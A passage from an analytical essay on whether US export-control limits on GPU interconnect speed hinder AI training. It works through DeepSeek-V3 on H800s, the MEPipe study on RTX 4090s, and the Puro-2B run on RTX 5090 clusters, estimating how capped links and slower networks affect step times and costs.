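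A year later the US government dropped the link condition. A press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) attributes the change to public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of the first rule's effect on national security. The rule itself gives a more specific clue. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) wrote that it had learned of further chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the restricted ones. It never states outright that slower links had failed to hold back training, but that is the most natural reading. (One of its replies to commenters says that it kept the transfer-rate parameter. The revised entry contains no such parameter, and the press release confirms the removal.)

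The new rule restricts any data-centre chip with a score of 4,800 or more, regardless of its links, and the H800 scores about 15,800. A second test, performance density, covers lower-scoring chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area, so that buyers can't replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes both changes as measures against workarounds. According to Export Compliance Daily, US officials said the density test would capture the A800 and H800, although both chips also exceed the 4,800 threshold.

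US controls still use link speed as a criterion. According to Berkeley Lab's summary, the 2022 rule also created a lower tier for chips with at least 8 trillion operations per second or a transfer rate of at least 150 GB/s. The 2023 rule kept that tier, which carries much lighter restrictions. Any modern GPU falls into it by arithmetic speed alone.

The US government restricted chips by link speed more strictly in 2025. Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a filing that on 9 April the government had begun to require a licence for exports to China of the H20, a chip designed to comply with the revised rule. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* (2025) reported that the government had also restricted AMD's MI308 chip. By late July, according to Fortune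 (2025), the United States had signalled that it might allow H20 sales. It is unclear whether the link criterion still applied in late 2026, or whether any bill then pending contained one.

These thresholds restrict only chips with fast links. The first rule therefore relied on roughly the same assumption as the proposal to cap consumer cards, that chips with slow links are of limited use for large training runs. DeepSeek's next cluster tested that assumption.

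### Training DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. Most of its layers do much of their computation in 256 small networks called experts. The model sends each token to eight of these, plus one expert that all tokens share, so it uses only 37 billion parameters per token. DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that the finished model performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading models of the time.

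Each H800 node has eight GPUs. The reduced NVLink carries 200 GB/s in each direction in theory and about 160 GB/s in practice. Each GPU also has its own 400-gigabit InfiniBand card, which carries 50 GB/s. Zhao and colleagues describe the eight cards per node as compensation for the slower NVLink, but An and colleagues describe the same ratio of one card per GPU as comparable to Nvidia's H100 servers. DeepSeek's network between nodes was therefore about as fast as an unrestricted cluster's.

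#### No tensor parallelism

DeepSeek trained the model without tensor parallelism, which Zhao and colleagues call inefficient under limited NVLink bandwidth. It used a pipeline with 16 stages instead, and spread the experts of each layer over 64 GPUs in eight nodes. DeepSeek could do without tensor parallelism only because its engineers reduced memory use enough. They did this partly by recomputing certain activations in the backward pass instead of storing them, and by keeping some optimizer data in 16-bit form.

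Spreading out the experts creates heavy traffic of its own, because in each of these layers a token's activations have to travel to the GPUs that hold its eight experts, and the results have to return. DeepSeek says this communication would have taken about as long as the computation.

#### Limiting expert traffic per node

A token's eight experts could be in eight different nodes, and the token would then have to cross the network eight times. DeepSeek changed the model to prevent this, putting 32 of each layer's experts in each node and limiting each token to experts in at most four nodes.

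A token now crosses the network at most four times per layer. Each time, it goes first to the GPU in the target node that has the same position as the sending GPU. That GPU then forwards it over NVLink to the GPUs with the right experts. NVLink is 3.2 times as fast as one network card, so a token can be sent to an average of 3.2 experts in each node before NVLink becomes the bottleneck. DeepSeek calculated that the model could have used up to 13 experts per token without slowing communication.

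DeepSeek wrote a pipeline schedule called DualPipe to overlap the remaining traffic with computation. It feeds in batches from both ends of the pipeline and pairs one batch's forward pass with another's backward pass, so the GPU computes for one while data for the other is in transit. DeepSeek also sent activations to the experts as 8-bit numbers, which halved the traffic in that direction. Communication still took up to 20 of each GPU's 132 processing units away from computation, which Zhao and colleagues attribute partly to the difference in speed between NVLink and the network.

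#### What the run needed

The full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours. The main stage, on 14.8 trillion tokens, used 2.664 million of those and took less than two months. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the full training cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

Zhao and colleagues estimate the computation at about 250 billion operations per token. Combined with the GPU-hours of the main stage, this implies that each GPU averaged about 386 TFLOP/s. That is 39% of the chip's peak for 16-bit arithmetic, though DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic, which has twice the peak. DeepSeek did not repeat the run on H100s, so nobody has measured how much time the slower NVLink added.

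The number of GPUs may have limited DeepSeek more than the links between them did. The company's network design could connect up to 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues write that it deployed just over 2,000 because of policy and regulatory constraints.

### How far the results apply to consumer cards

Each cluster differs from a consumer one in its own way. The last column of the table shows an assumed consumer setup with eight RTX 5090 cards under the cap and a single 100-gigabit Ethernet port.

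| | Fire-Flyer 2 before the bridges | H800 cluster | Capped RTX 5090 node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory per card | 40 GB | 80 GB | 32 GB |
| Path inside the node, one way | 27 GB/s (GPU to main memory) | 200 GB/s | 31.5 GB/s |
| Network per node | 25 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 12.5 GB/s |
| Network per GPU | 3.1 GB/s | 50 GB/s | 1.6 GB/s |

The H800 is a weak test of the cap because its reduced NVLink is still more than six times as fast as the path between two capped RTX 5090 cards, and even its network card is faster than that path. DeepSeek trained a leading model, DeepSeek-V3, with NVLink cut by more than half, but the result might have been different without any NVLink.

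Fire-Flyer 2 is much closer to capped consumer hardware. Its original links were about as slow as those of capped cards, and its network was only twice as fast as 100-gigabit Ethernet. Its results suggest that gradient exchange through main memory works on more than a thousand GPUs, and that pipelines across nodes keep 512 of them reasonably busy on a 13-billion-parameter model. These results depend heavily on the network. On 10-gigabit Ethernet, which is a twentieth as fast as DeepSeek's network, exchanging 6.5 GB of gradients would take more than 10 seconds. That is longer than the whole step took on 512 GPUs, so the cap would hardly affect the total step time.

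HFReduce also depends on server hardware. DeepSeek's nodes have 16 channels of main memory, whereas a gaming PC usually has two, with a practical speed of perhaps 80 GB/s. But a PC with two cards needs only about 12 memory operations per byte of gradients, so its memory would still allow 6.7 GB/s, which is more than a 25-gigabit network can carry.

The effect of expertise is harder to quantify. An and colleagues credit several dozen in-house developers with the software for Fire-Flyer 2, and DeepSeek-V3 required custom low-level communication code. A less experienced group would lose more time to slow GPU links. This advantage may not last, since DeepSeek has described its methods in detail and open-sourced its software for mixture-of-experts communication.

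A model like DeepSeek-V3 would be a poor fit for consumer nodes even with that software. At 16 bytes per parameter, its training state would take up 10.7 TB, all the memory of 42 nodes with eight 32 GB cards each. The expert traffic would be a bigger problem, and the network would limit training well before the cap did. Sending a token's activations to four nodes and back takes about 86 kilobytes per layer, or about 10.5 MB for all 61 layers over the forward and backward passes. Eight cards at 100 TFLOP/s each could process about 3,200 tokens per second, so each node would have to send up to 34 GB/s over the network, but a 100-gigabit port carries only 12.5 GB/s. Inside the node, each card would have to send and receive about 8 GB/s for the same tokens, half of the 16 GB/s that the capped path carries each way when both directions are busy.

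## Training Llama models on 64 RTX 4090 cards

DeepSeek's older cluster had slow links but data-centre GPUs. *MEPipe* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparable test on gaming cards. The researchers timed the training of Meta's open Llama 2 models, with about 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters, on 64 RTX 4090s without NVLink.

The cluster had eight nodes, each with eight 24 GB cards, two processors and 512 GB of main memory. The cards communicated over PCIe 4.0, which carries at most 32 GB/s in each direction, half as much as PCIe 5.0. The nodes communicated over 100-gigabit InfiniBand, which has the same rated speed as the fastest Ethernet considered so far.

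Sun and colleagues don't say whether P2P was available. Nvidia doesn't support it on the RTX 4090, and their list of required software doesn't include a modified driver, so the links were probably capped. If so, data moving between two cards had to pass through host memory, which would have limited traffic to about 16 GB/s, half the speed of the bus.

### Why activations fill the cards

Sun and colleagues ruled out tensor parallelism because it sends too much data for these links. Instead, they split the models by layers into pipelines, which divides the parameters among the cards. With the 13-billion-parameter model in eight stages, each card holds about 6 GB of parameters and gradients. Optimizer data, spread over all 64 cards, adds a little over 2 GB per card.

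Activations are harder to divide. A card has to keep the activations from each forward pass until the matching backward pass, which uses them to compute gradients. In the ordinary one-forward-one-backward schedule, the first card of an eight-stage pipeline starts eight sequences before the backward pass for the first one reaches it. It stores an eighth of the activations for each, which adds up to the activations of one whole sequence. With 16 stages, it would store a sixteenth for each of 16 sequences, so a longer pipeline doesn't lower its peak activation memory.

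That peak can exceed the card's memory. A later paper on the same memory problem within a single machine, *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026), reports that one 16,000-token sequence produces 68 GB of activations in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Activations grow in proportion to sequence length, so 4,096 tokens would need about 17 GB. The 13-billion-parameter model has more and wider layers, so it would need roughly 25 GB.

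Besides tensor parallelism, two common remedies for a memory shortage are recomputing activations and context parallelism. Recomputing activations reduces the memory they need by about 90%, according to Sun and colleagues, but requires extra computation. Context parallelism divides each sequence among several cards, which must then exchange data within every layer. It sends less data than tensor parallelism but still puts a substantial load on slow links. The cap therefore makes a memory shortage harder to solve, because it slows the methods that divide activations among cards.

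### Slice-level scheduling

MEPipe, the system that Sun and colleagues built, reduces activation memory by changing the order of the work. It has three parts:

1. It cuts each sequence into slices and sends them through the pipeline one at a time. This works because each token in these models depends only on earlier tokens. A card can process the first slice before it has seen the second, as long as it keeps the intermediate results that later slices need. The idea comes from *TeraPipe* (2021).
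2. It starts the backward pass early. TeraPipe runs the forward passes of all sequences first, so activations pile up. MEPipe starts the backward pass of a sequence as soon as its last slice has reached the end of the pipeline, then alternates between forward and backward passes, slice by slice.
3. It postpones some of the backward pass. Qi, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism*, split the backward pass into two calculations. The previous stage is waiting for the gradients of the activations, but nobody needs the gradients of the parameters until the end of the step. MEPipe breaks the second calculation into single matrix multiplications and runs them while a card would otherwise wait for data.

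A small example shows the effect of the first two parts. Two cards each hold half a model and train on two sequences, X and Y, each cut into two slices. A forward pass (F) and a backward pass (B) each take one unit of time here, though real backward passes take about twice as long as forward ones. The backward passes take the slices in reverse order because the gradients for an early slice depend partly on the later one.

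| Time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card 1 | F X1 | F X2 | F Y1 | idle | B X2 | F Y2 | B X1 | idle | B Y2 | B Y1 |
| Card 2 | idle | F X1 | F X2 | B X2 | F Y1 | B X1 | F Y2 | B Y2 | B Y1 | idle |

Card 1 stores activations for at most three slices at a time. Each slice on one card accounts for a quarter of a sequence's activations, so the peak is three quarters of a sequence. Without slicing, card 1 would have to start both X and Y before the first backward pass, which would raise the peak to a whole sequence. The step would also take 12 units instead of 10.

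If three slices are still too many, card 1 can delay Y1 until after its first backward pass. The peak then falls to half a sequence, but the step takes 12 units again. MEPipe estimates how much memory is free and picks the fastest schedule that fits. *BSIPipe* (Ni and Chen, 2026) describes this as inserting idle time to save memory, which reduces throughput.

The postponed work fills the remaining gaps. Card 2 could leave some parameter gradients until time 10, when it would otherwise be idle, and send its other results to card 1 sooner. It would have to keep the activations for longer, but it has room because it never stores more than two slices. Postponing work also evens out the differences in time between slices. Later slices take longer because their tokens have to be compared with all the earlier ones, though Sun and colleagues put this comparison at under 10% of the total work for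 a 7-billion-parameter model with 4,096 tokens.

For the 13-billion-parameter model, Sun and colleagues used eight stages and four slices. By their formula, the first card then stores 11/32 of a sequence's activations, about a third of what the ordinary schedule needs. On the estimate above, that is under 9 GB instead of 25 GB. Slicing adds no traffic between cards, but GPUs process small pieces less efficiently. With eight slices instead of one, the layers ran 12.6% slower.

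*Seq1F1B* (2024) alternated forward and backward passes by slice on A100s before MEPipe did. *SlimPipe* (2025) and Ni and Chen have since developed the approach further for long sequences, so work on data-centre GPUs may keep improving a method that also helps consumer cards.

### Speed and cost

Sun and colleagues compared MEPipe with three kinds of pipeline schedule: the ordinary one, an interleaved one, and two versions of Qi and colleagues' method. They searched for the fastest layout for each, including layouts with context parallelism and, where the method allowed it, recomputation. MEPipe was up to 1.68 times as fast as these rivals and 1.35 times as fast on average. (The main text gives the maximum as 1.86 in two places, but the average fits 1.68.)

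The table shows the results with 128 sequences of 4,096 tokens per step. Sun and colleagues removed two layers from each model to balance the pipeline. They also ran the models on 32 A100s with 80 GB of memory each, connected by NVLink and an 800-gigabit network.

| Model | Speedup over other schedules | Step on 64 RTX 4090s | Step on 32 A100s | TFLOP/s per RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 1.09 | 3.17 s | 3.22 s | 112 |
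| Llama 13B | 1.36 | 5.85 s | 6.13 s | 116 |
| Llama 34B | 1.22 | 17.04 s | 16.17 s | 102 |

Two consumer cards thus did about as much work as one A100. For the 13-billion-parameter model, Sun and colleagues report an MFU of 35% on the RTX 4090s, while their figures for the A100s imply 71%. Most of this gap comes from the peak speed they divided by to get the MFU, rather than from the slow links. *NVIDIA Ada GPU Architecture* lists the RTX 4090's peak in 16-bit arithmetic as 330 TFLOP/s if the card adds up the products in 16-bit form, and 165 if it adds them up in 32-bit form. Sun and colleagues used 32-bit sums, which are more accurate, but divided by the higher peak. Dividing by the lower one gives the RTX 4090s an MFU of 70%, almost the same as that of the A100s.

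The claim that the consumer cluster was 2.5 times as cost-effective is based on server purchase prices in October 2024. A server with eight RTX 4090s cost about $30,000, and one with eight A100s cost about $150,000. The same training speed takes eight consumer servers, at $240,000, or four A100 servers, at $600,000. The consumer cards draw more than twice as much power for the same work, but Sun and colleagues estimate that, at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, the A100 cluster's electricity savings would take about 24 years to make up for its higher purchase price.

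The advantage is smaller at rental prices. Luo, Gao and colleagues list $2.32 per hour for a server with eight RTX 4090s and $8.16 for one with eight A800s, the export version of the A100. If two RTX 4090 servers match one A800 server, they are about 1.8 times as cost-effective.

### What limited the runs

Memory determined which methods could run. The 34-billion-parameter model left only about 5 GB per card for activations, even with 16 stages. MEPipe had to cut each sequence into 16 slices, and the only other method that fit, the ordinary schedule, needed both recomputation and context parallelism. Memory was less tight for the 7-billion-parameter model, where two of the other methods needed neither recomputation nor context parallelism, and MEPipe's lead fell to 9%. At 16 bytes per parameter, a node with eight 24 GB cards can hold the training state of at most 12 billion parameters, compared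 with 16 billion for the 32 GB cards in the worked estimate.

Idle time in the pipeline mattered most when the batch was small. By Sun and colleagues' formula, MEPipe's idle share for the 13-billion-parameter model is 10% with 128 sequences per step, 18% with 64 and 30% with 32. Computing parameter gradients during the idle gaps lowers these shares, and improved performance by 9.4% in the test with 64 sequences. The competing systems had even more idle time with small batches, so MEPipe's largest speedup, 1.68 times, came with 32 sequences.

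The effect of the cap has to be estimated from step times, because Sun and colleagues did not vary the links alone. With 32 sequences, the fastest layout of the ordinary schedule took 3.20 seconds per step. If MEPipe's 1.68x speedup is relative to that layout, MEPipe took about 1.90 seconds. With 128 sequences, MEPipe took 5.85 seconds, so each additional sequence added about 41 milliseconds. At that rate, 128 sequences account for 5.26 seconds, which leaves about 0.6 seconds per step that don't depend on batch size.

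Those 0.6 seconds include the idle time at both ends of the pipeline, the parameter update and any gradient exchange that didn't overlap with computing. Even if the gradient exchange took all 0.6 seconds and P2P halved that time, the step would be 5% shorter with 128 sequences and 15% shorter with 32. During the rest of the step, the cards averaged about 129 TFLOP/s, or 78% of the lower peak, so they can't have spent much time waiting for activations either.

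This estimate is relevant to the cap only if the gradients travelled inside the nodes. Sun and colleagues don't describe how they placed the stages, but if each pipeline had been inside one node, every node would have had to send about 43 GB of gradients over the network per step. With one 100-gigabit port per node, that would take 3.5 seconds, longer than the whole step with 32 sequences. Most of the gradient exchange must therefore have used the links inside the nodes, while the pipelines ran across nodes.

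This layout still needs a fast network. In a step with 128 sequences, a node in the middle of the pipelines sends about 10.7 GB of activations and their gradients. That takes 0.9 seconds at 100 gigabits per second but 8.6 seconds at 10 gigabits per second, which is longer than the measured step. On 10-gigabit Ethernet, the network would have limited training speed with or without the cap.

The smaller batches also served to imitate larger clusters. Llama 2 used 1,024 sequences per step, so with 128, 64 and 32 sequences, each of the 64 cards had as much work as it would in a cluster of 512, 1,024 or 2,048 cards. This reproduces the computing and idle time of a larger cluster but not its network traffic. With more replicas, nodes that hold the same layers would also have to exchange gradients. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would take 0.4 to 0.5 seconds per step at 100 gigabits per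 second, which is small compared with the 5.85-second step for 512 cards but about a quarter of the 1.90-second step for 2,048.

Sun and colleagues measured training speed but did not train any of the models to completion. Each test ran for 100 steps, and they averaged the speed over the last ten. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 100 steps take about ten minutes. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 32 days at the measured speed, long enough for hardware faults and numerical errors to matter. Based on failure rates for A100s, they estimate that faults would waste less than 5% of the time on a thousand RTX 4090s. They also warn that 16-bit training is prone to producing numbers too large or too small for the format. Two of them later worked with Luo and colleagues on the RTX 5090 cluster and completed a training run there.

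## Training a 2-billion-parameter model on 96 RTX 5090 cards

In August 2026, Luo and colleagues, mainly from Tsinghua University, reported a complete training run on gaming cards. Their model, Puro-2B, has about 2 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP. The run produced a finished model that anyone can download, while the 64-card study of Llama models only timed short tests.

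Luo and colleagues removed the cap in this run by using modified drivers that allowed P2P inside each node and direct transfers between the GPUs and the network card. They connected the nodes with 400-gigabit InfiniBand, four times as fast as 100-gigabit Ethernet. The run shows what RTX 5090 cards can do with good connections, and its measurements can be used to estimate how much slower it would have been with the stock driver.

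The run had two phases. The team began with 24 cards and later expanded the cluster to 96.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cards | 24 | 96 |
| Nodes | 3 | 12 |
| Tokens | 439 billion | 960 billion |
| Duration | 10.4 days | 7.2 days |
| Time per step | 12.9 s | 4.05 s |
| Median speed per card | 238 TFLOP/s | 192 TFLOP/s |

Every step processed 1,536 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 6.3 million tokens, so the step times follow from the durations. The 96 cards together match about 20 H100s in peak 16-bit arithmetic speed.

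### Quality and cost

The team's download page, thu-pacman's *Puro 2B Base*, compares the model with two that Alibaba released in 2024. Puro-2B averages 57.8% over 15 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and knowledge, which places it between Qwen2.5-1.5B (60.7%) and the older Qwen2-1.5B (55.1%). A newer Alibaba model of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B, averages 65.3% on the same benchmarks. Luo and colleagues did not check all their training data for benchmark questions, so Puro-2B's scores may be slightly too high.

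The run used 22,514 GPU-hours, which cost about $6,900 at $0.31 per GPU-hour. Nvidia's licence terms restrict the public rental of RTX 5090 cards, so Luo and colleagues calculated this rate from the cost of their hardware and electricity, spread over five years. A version that stopped halfway through phase 2 cost about $4,400 and still scored slightly higher than Qwen2-1.5B.

These figures cover only the GPU time of the final run. They leave out:

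- collecting and preparing the data
- preliminary experiments and failed runs
- evaluation and any training after the main run
- processors, storage and networking
- the researchers' work.

The missing network cost matters because a fast network allowed 12 nodes to train one model efficiently. Yanfu Investments also donated GPU resources, so the team didn't have to pay for all of its computing.

By the same accounting, Luo and colleagues estimate that Qwen2.5-1.5B would cost about $217,000 to reproduce on H100s, more than 30 times as much. Their figures imply that Qwen2.5-1.5B took about ten times as much computation, so cheaper hardware explains only about a threefold difference in cost.

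Luo and colleagues write that "policy and cost constraints" put data-centre GPUs of the same generation, such as Nvidia's GB200, out of their reach, so they used gaming cards.

### How the team split the model

Luo and colleagues avoided tensor parallelism because it requires frequent data exchanges. They combined pipeline parallelism with data parallelism and kept each pipeline inside one node. In phase 1, each pipeline had two cards, so a node held four replicas and the cluster held 12. In phase 2, each pipeline had four cards, so a node held two replicas and the cluster held 24.

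Luo and colleagues kept each pipeline inside a node to reduce the effect of delays between cards. The gradient exchange then has to cross the network, but a 2-billion-parameter model has only about 4 GB of 16-bit gradients. DeepSeek instead ran pipelines across nodes when it trained LLaMA-13B.

The pipelines themselves need little bandwidth. Given the model's width of 2,048, I calculate that the busiest cards send and receive about 2.1 GB of activations and their gradients per step in either phase. Even the capped path could carry that in 0.13 seconds.

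Memory was tight despite the model's small size. At 16 bytes per parameter, its training state takes about 32.5 GB, slightly more than one card holds. Pipelines divided the parameters among the cards, and the team also spread out the optimizer data. Their optimizer, MuonH, works best on whole matrices, so the software assigned them whole to cards based on each card's free memory. Luo and colleagues describe this balancing as important for fitting the training state into 32 GB.

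The output layer complicated the split further because it scores 151,936 possible tokens, which takes as much computation as several ordinary layers. The team therefore gave the last card in each pipeline fewer layers. In phase 1, the two cards had 18 and 10 of the 28 layers, and in phase 2, the four cards had 9, 9, 9 and 1. This balanced the computing time but put more of the memory load on the first card.

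Luo and colleagues did 72% of the computation in 8-bit arithmetic, which has twice the peak speed of 16-bit arithmetic on these cards. This made training 1.36 times as fast in a test with a slightly smaller model. MFU, measured against a peak weighted for the mix of 8-bit and 16-bit work, was about 73% in phase 1 and, by the same calculation, 59% in phase 2.

The links matter more because each card is fast. At 238 TFLOP/s, a card is more than twice as fast as the worked estimate assumed, so each step has less than half as much computing time to offset a slow exchange.

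### Why each card slowed down in phase 2

Using four times as many cards made each step only 3.2 times as fast. Luo and colleagues attribute the shortfall to Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a job that don't speed up with more processors limit the gain from adding them. They write that exchanging gradients took up a larger share of the shorter steps in this run.

The step times support this explanation. With perfect scaling, a step on 96 cards would have taken 3.2 seconds instead of 4.05, so about 0.8 seconds were lost. Longer pipelines account for part of the loss. Each replica processed 64 micro-batches per step in phase 1 but 32 in phase 2, while the number of pipeline stages rose from two to four. By the formula in the worked estimate, the idle share rose from 1.5% to 8.6%, which explains a little over 0.2 seconds of the lost time.

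The remaining 0.6 seconds are consistent with a fixed overhead of about 0.8 seconds per step in both phases, which would include the gradient exchange and the parameter update. This overhead takes up 6% of a step on 24 cards and 19% on 96. These figures are approximate because they assume that all other computing sped up exactly fourfold.

### Measurements with and without direct transfers

Each node had two processors with four cards attached to each. Luo and colleagues measured all-reduce bus bandwidth in three arrangements.

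| Cards in the all-reduce | Direct transfer tested | Without | With | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, on one processor | P2P | 16.33 GB/s | 46.31 GB/s | 2.8 times |
| 8, in one node | P2P | 14.75 GB/s | 27.34 GB/s | 1.9 times |
| 24, in three nodes | GPU to network card | 8.87 GB/s | 19.93 GB/s | 2.2 times |

P2P helps most when all the cards are attached to the same processor. With eight cards, some of the data must cross the link between the two processors, which limits the gain. In some machines, P2P can be slower than host-staged transfers. Luo and colleagues warn that heavy P2P traffic can cause congestion on processors that are poor at forwarding data between cards, as low-end models often are. On such machines, the cap would reduce performance little or not at all.

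#### Direct transfer between a GPU and the network card

The 24-card result depends on GPUDirect RDMA. RDMA (remote direct memory access) lets a network card move data between two machines' memories without the processors copying it, and GPUDirect RDMA extends this to GPU memory. Without it, the sending GPU first copies its data into a buffer in main memory, as *Demystifying NCCL* describes, and the data passes through main memory again on the receiving machine.

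NVIDIA's *Developing a Linux Kernel Module using GPUDirect RDMA* lists the feature for the company's Tesla data-centre GPUs and Quadro workstation GPUs. According to the same document, transfers are fastest when only PCIe switches lie between the GPU and the network card. They are slower through a processor, and may be extremely slow or unreliable across the link between two processors.

Each node used to train Puro-2B had one network card, attached to one of its two processors, so half of the GPUs had to use the link between processors to reach it. Direct transfers still more than doubled the bandwidth across 24 GPUs, and Luo and colleagues think a network card on each processor could increase the gain.

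GPUDirect RDMA builds on P2P, but a driver that allows P2P does not automatically allow GPUDirect RDMA. Luo and colleagues don't state whether P2P was already on when they measured the lower 24-card figure of 8.87 GB/s. The increase to 19.93 GB/s may therefore come from GPUDirect RDMA alone or from both features together.

### What the stock driver would have cost

Luo and colleagues say that the same training recipe also works with the stock driver, at lower bandwidth between nodes. They don't report such a run, but their measurements allow an estimate.

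The model has 2.03 billion parameters, so its 16-bit gradients total 4.06 GB. In an all-reduce over 24 cards, each card must move 1.92 times that amount, or 7.8 GB, according to the bus bandwidth formula in *What is the busBW in nccl-tests?*. This takes 0.39 seconds at 19.93 GB/s and 0.88 seconds at the stock driver's 8.87 GB/s. The stock driver would therefore add about 0.5 seconds per step, which is 4% of a 12.9-second step on 24 cards and 12% of a 4.05-second step on 96.

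Over the whole run, that comes to about 30 extra hours and $700. The run would have taken 18.8 days instead of 17.6.

This estimate treats the gradient exchange as one all-reduce, although the run had a separate exchange for each pipeline stage. The difference should be small, because the stages in a node share the same network port. The estimate also uses the 24-card bandwidth for the 96-card cluster, where bandwidth may have been lower.

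Three other assumptions could change the result:

1. **Overlap.** The estimate assumes that the exchange doesn't overlap with computing. With ordinary software, overlap could hide only about 0.1 seconds of it, the length of the last micro-batch's backward pass.
2. **Size of the gradients.** Luo and colleagues kept the data they sent between cards in 16-bit form but added up gradients in 32-bit form, so it isn't entirely clear which form the gradient exchange used. If everything in the exchange were 32-bit, the penalty would double to about 1 second, or 8% on 24 cards and 24% on 96. NVIDIA's *Distributed Optimizer* describes a mixed version in which the cards add up 32-bit gradients while the model's parameters are 16-bit. If the updated parameters then travel in 16-bit form, the penalty is about 0.7 seconds.
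3. **P2P in the lower measurement.** If P2P was on when the team measured 8.87 GB/s, the estimate leaves out the effect of the cap inside the node. Slower summing there would add up to 0.1 seconds per step, and slower pipeline traffic up to another 0.1. With 16-bit gradients, the total penalty would then be about 0.7 seconds on 24 cards and 0.6 seconds on 96, or 5% and 16%.

The doubled figure for 32-bit gradients is probably close to the maximum for the exchange between nodes. At that figure, the exchange would take 0.8 seconds even with direct transfers. This would fill the entire fixed part of each step, as estimated from the step times, and leave no time for the parameter update.

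Most of this penalty probably comes from the lack of GPUDirect RDMA, not from the cap itself. If a driver allowed GPUDirect RDMA but blocked P2P between cards, the cap would add at most 0.2 seconds inside the node, slowing the 24-card phase by under 2% and the 96-card phase by about 4%.

### The same run on ordinary Ethernet

A group with consumer cards may not have 400-gigabit InfiniBand, so the next table shows how the times change on slower networks. The layout, the 16-bit gradients and the assumption of no overlap stay the same. Every node sends 7.8 GB per step, and the Ethernet links run at their full rated speed. All the times except those in the first row are estimates.

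| Driver and network | Gradient exchange | Step on 24 cards | Step on 96 cards | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified driver, 400-gigabit InfiniBand (actual run) | 0.39 s (estimate) | 12.9 s | 4.05 s | 17.6 days |
| Stock driver, 400-gigabit InfiniBand | 0.88 s | 13.4 s | 4.5 s | 18.8 days |
| Stock driver, 25-gigabit Ethernet | 2.5 s | 15.0 s | 6.2 s | 23 days |
| Stock driver, 10-gigabit Ethernet | 6.2 s | 18.8 s | 9.9 s | 33 days |

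On 25-gigabit Ethernet, a step would take 16% longer on 24 cards and 52% longer on 96. On 10-gigabit Ethernet, it would take 45% longer on 24 cards and nearly two and a half times as long on 96. With the slower network, going from 24 cards to 96 would less than double the training speed.

A modified driver would hardly help on these networks. *Demystifying NCCL* explains that NCCL always sends data through main memory when a network card doesn't support RDMA, so GPUDirect RDMA has no effect. Some Ethernet cards support RDMA, but even the slower 24-card measurement, 8.87 GB/s, is almost three times the 3.1 GB/s that 25-gigabit Ethernet can carry.

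In a ring all-reduce, the links inside each node work at the same time as the network between nodes, so the slow network would hide most of the difference between capped and uncapped cards. Even without this overlap, the cap would add at most 0.2 seconds per step. That is 1 to 3% of the Ethernet step times in the table, far less than the time the slower network adds.

At 238 TFLOP/s per card and 6.3 million tokens per step, the formula from the worked estimate puts the break-even point at about 6 nodes with 10 gigabits per second and 15 with 25. Phase 2 used 12 nodes, about twice the 10-gigabit figure. A group with 10-gigabit Ethernet would therefore have good reason to use fewer nodes, run pipelines across them or exchange gradients less often.

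### Larger clusters and larger models

The stock driver would slow training by a larger percentage on a larger cluster. If the fixed overhead stayed at 0.8 seconds and the pipelines still had four stages, 192 cards would take about 2.6 seconds per step with direct transfers. The extra 0.5 seconds from the stock driver would slow training by 19%. Even with direct transfers, 192 cards would be only 1.6 times as fast as 96, because the exchange, the parameter update and the idle time in the pipelines would take up over 40% of each step.

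A larger batch would help, but very large batches waste computation (see the worked estimate). Puro-2B's batch was already 50% larger than the 4 million tokens assumed in that estimate.

Training a small model on many tokens also made the run easier on the hardware. Puro-2B was trained on about 700 tokens per parameter, far more than the 20 or so that make the best use of a fixed amount of computation. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP would train a model with about 12 billion parameters on 240 billion tokens. Its training state would take about 190 GB, or three quarters of the memory in an eight-card node, leaving about 8 GB per card for activations and everything else.

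Small models trained on a lot of data are cheaper to run afterwards, but Luo and colleagues say that the memory and communication limits of the RTX 5090 also influenced their choice of a small model. They expect that a larger model or cluster would need a new design for both memory and communication, and they name memory as a possible bottleneck for larger models.

The run was also small compared with the training of leading models. DeepSeek-V3's main training stage took about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 220 times as much as Puro-2B. At their phase 2 speed, the 96 cards would need more than six years for that much computation. Together they have about 3 TB of memory, less than a third of what DeepSeek-V3's training state would need at 16 bytes per parameter.

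## Splitting a model across home computers over the internet

The cards that trained Puro-2B were in twelve machines on a fast network. At the other extreme, each computer contributes a single card over a home internet connection. The cap doesn't affect a computer with one card. All traffic between cards crosses the internet, where a 200-megabit connection carries 0.025 GB/s, a fiftieth of the speed of 10-gigabit Ethernet.

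Ordinary data parallelism doesn't work at that speed. For the 3-billion-parameter model in the worked estimate, each node would send about 12 GB per step, which would take eight minutes. Replicas can synchronise less often, but each participant then needs enough memory for a whole model. The alternative is a pipeline across many homes, in which each card holds only a few layers.

### Pipelines that route around missing computers

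An ordinary pipeline runs at the speed of its slowest member and stops when any member leaves. Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *SWARM Parallelism*, proposed a pipeline without fixed members. Several computers hold copies of each stage, and every small batch takes its own route:

1. A program called a trainer, which needs no GPU, sends the batch to one of the computers serving the first stage. It picks the one with the least total processing time so far, so a card that is twice as fast gets twice as many batches.
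2. The batch continues to a computer in the second stage, and so on to the last. The gradients then travel back through the stages.
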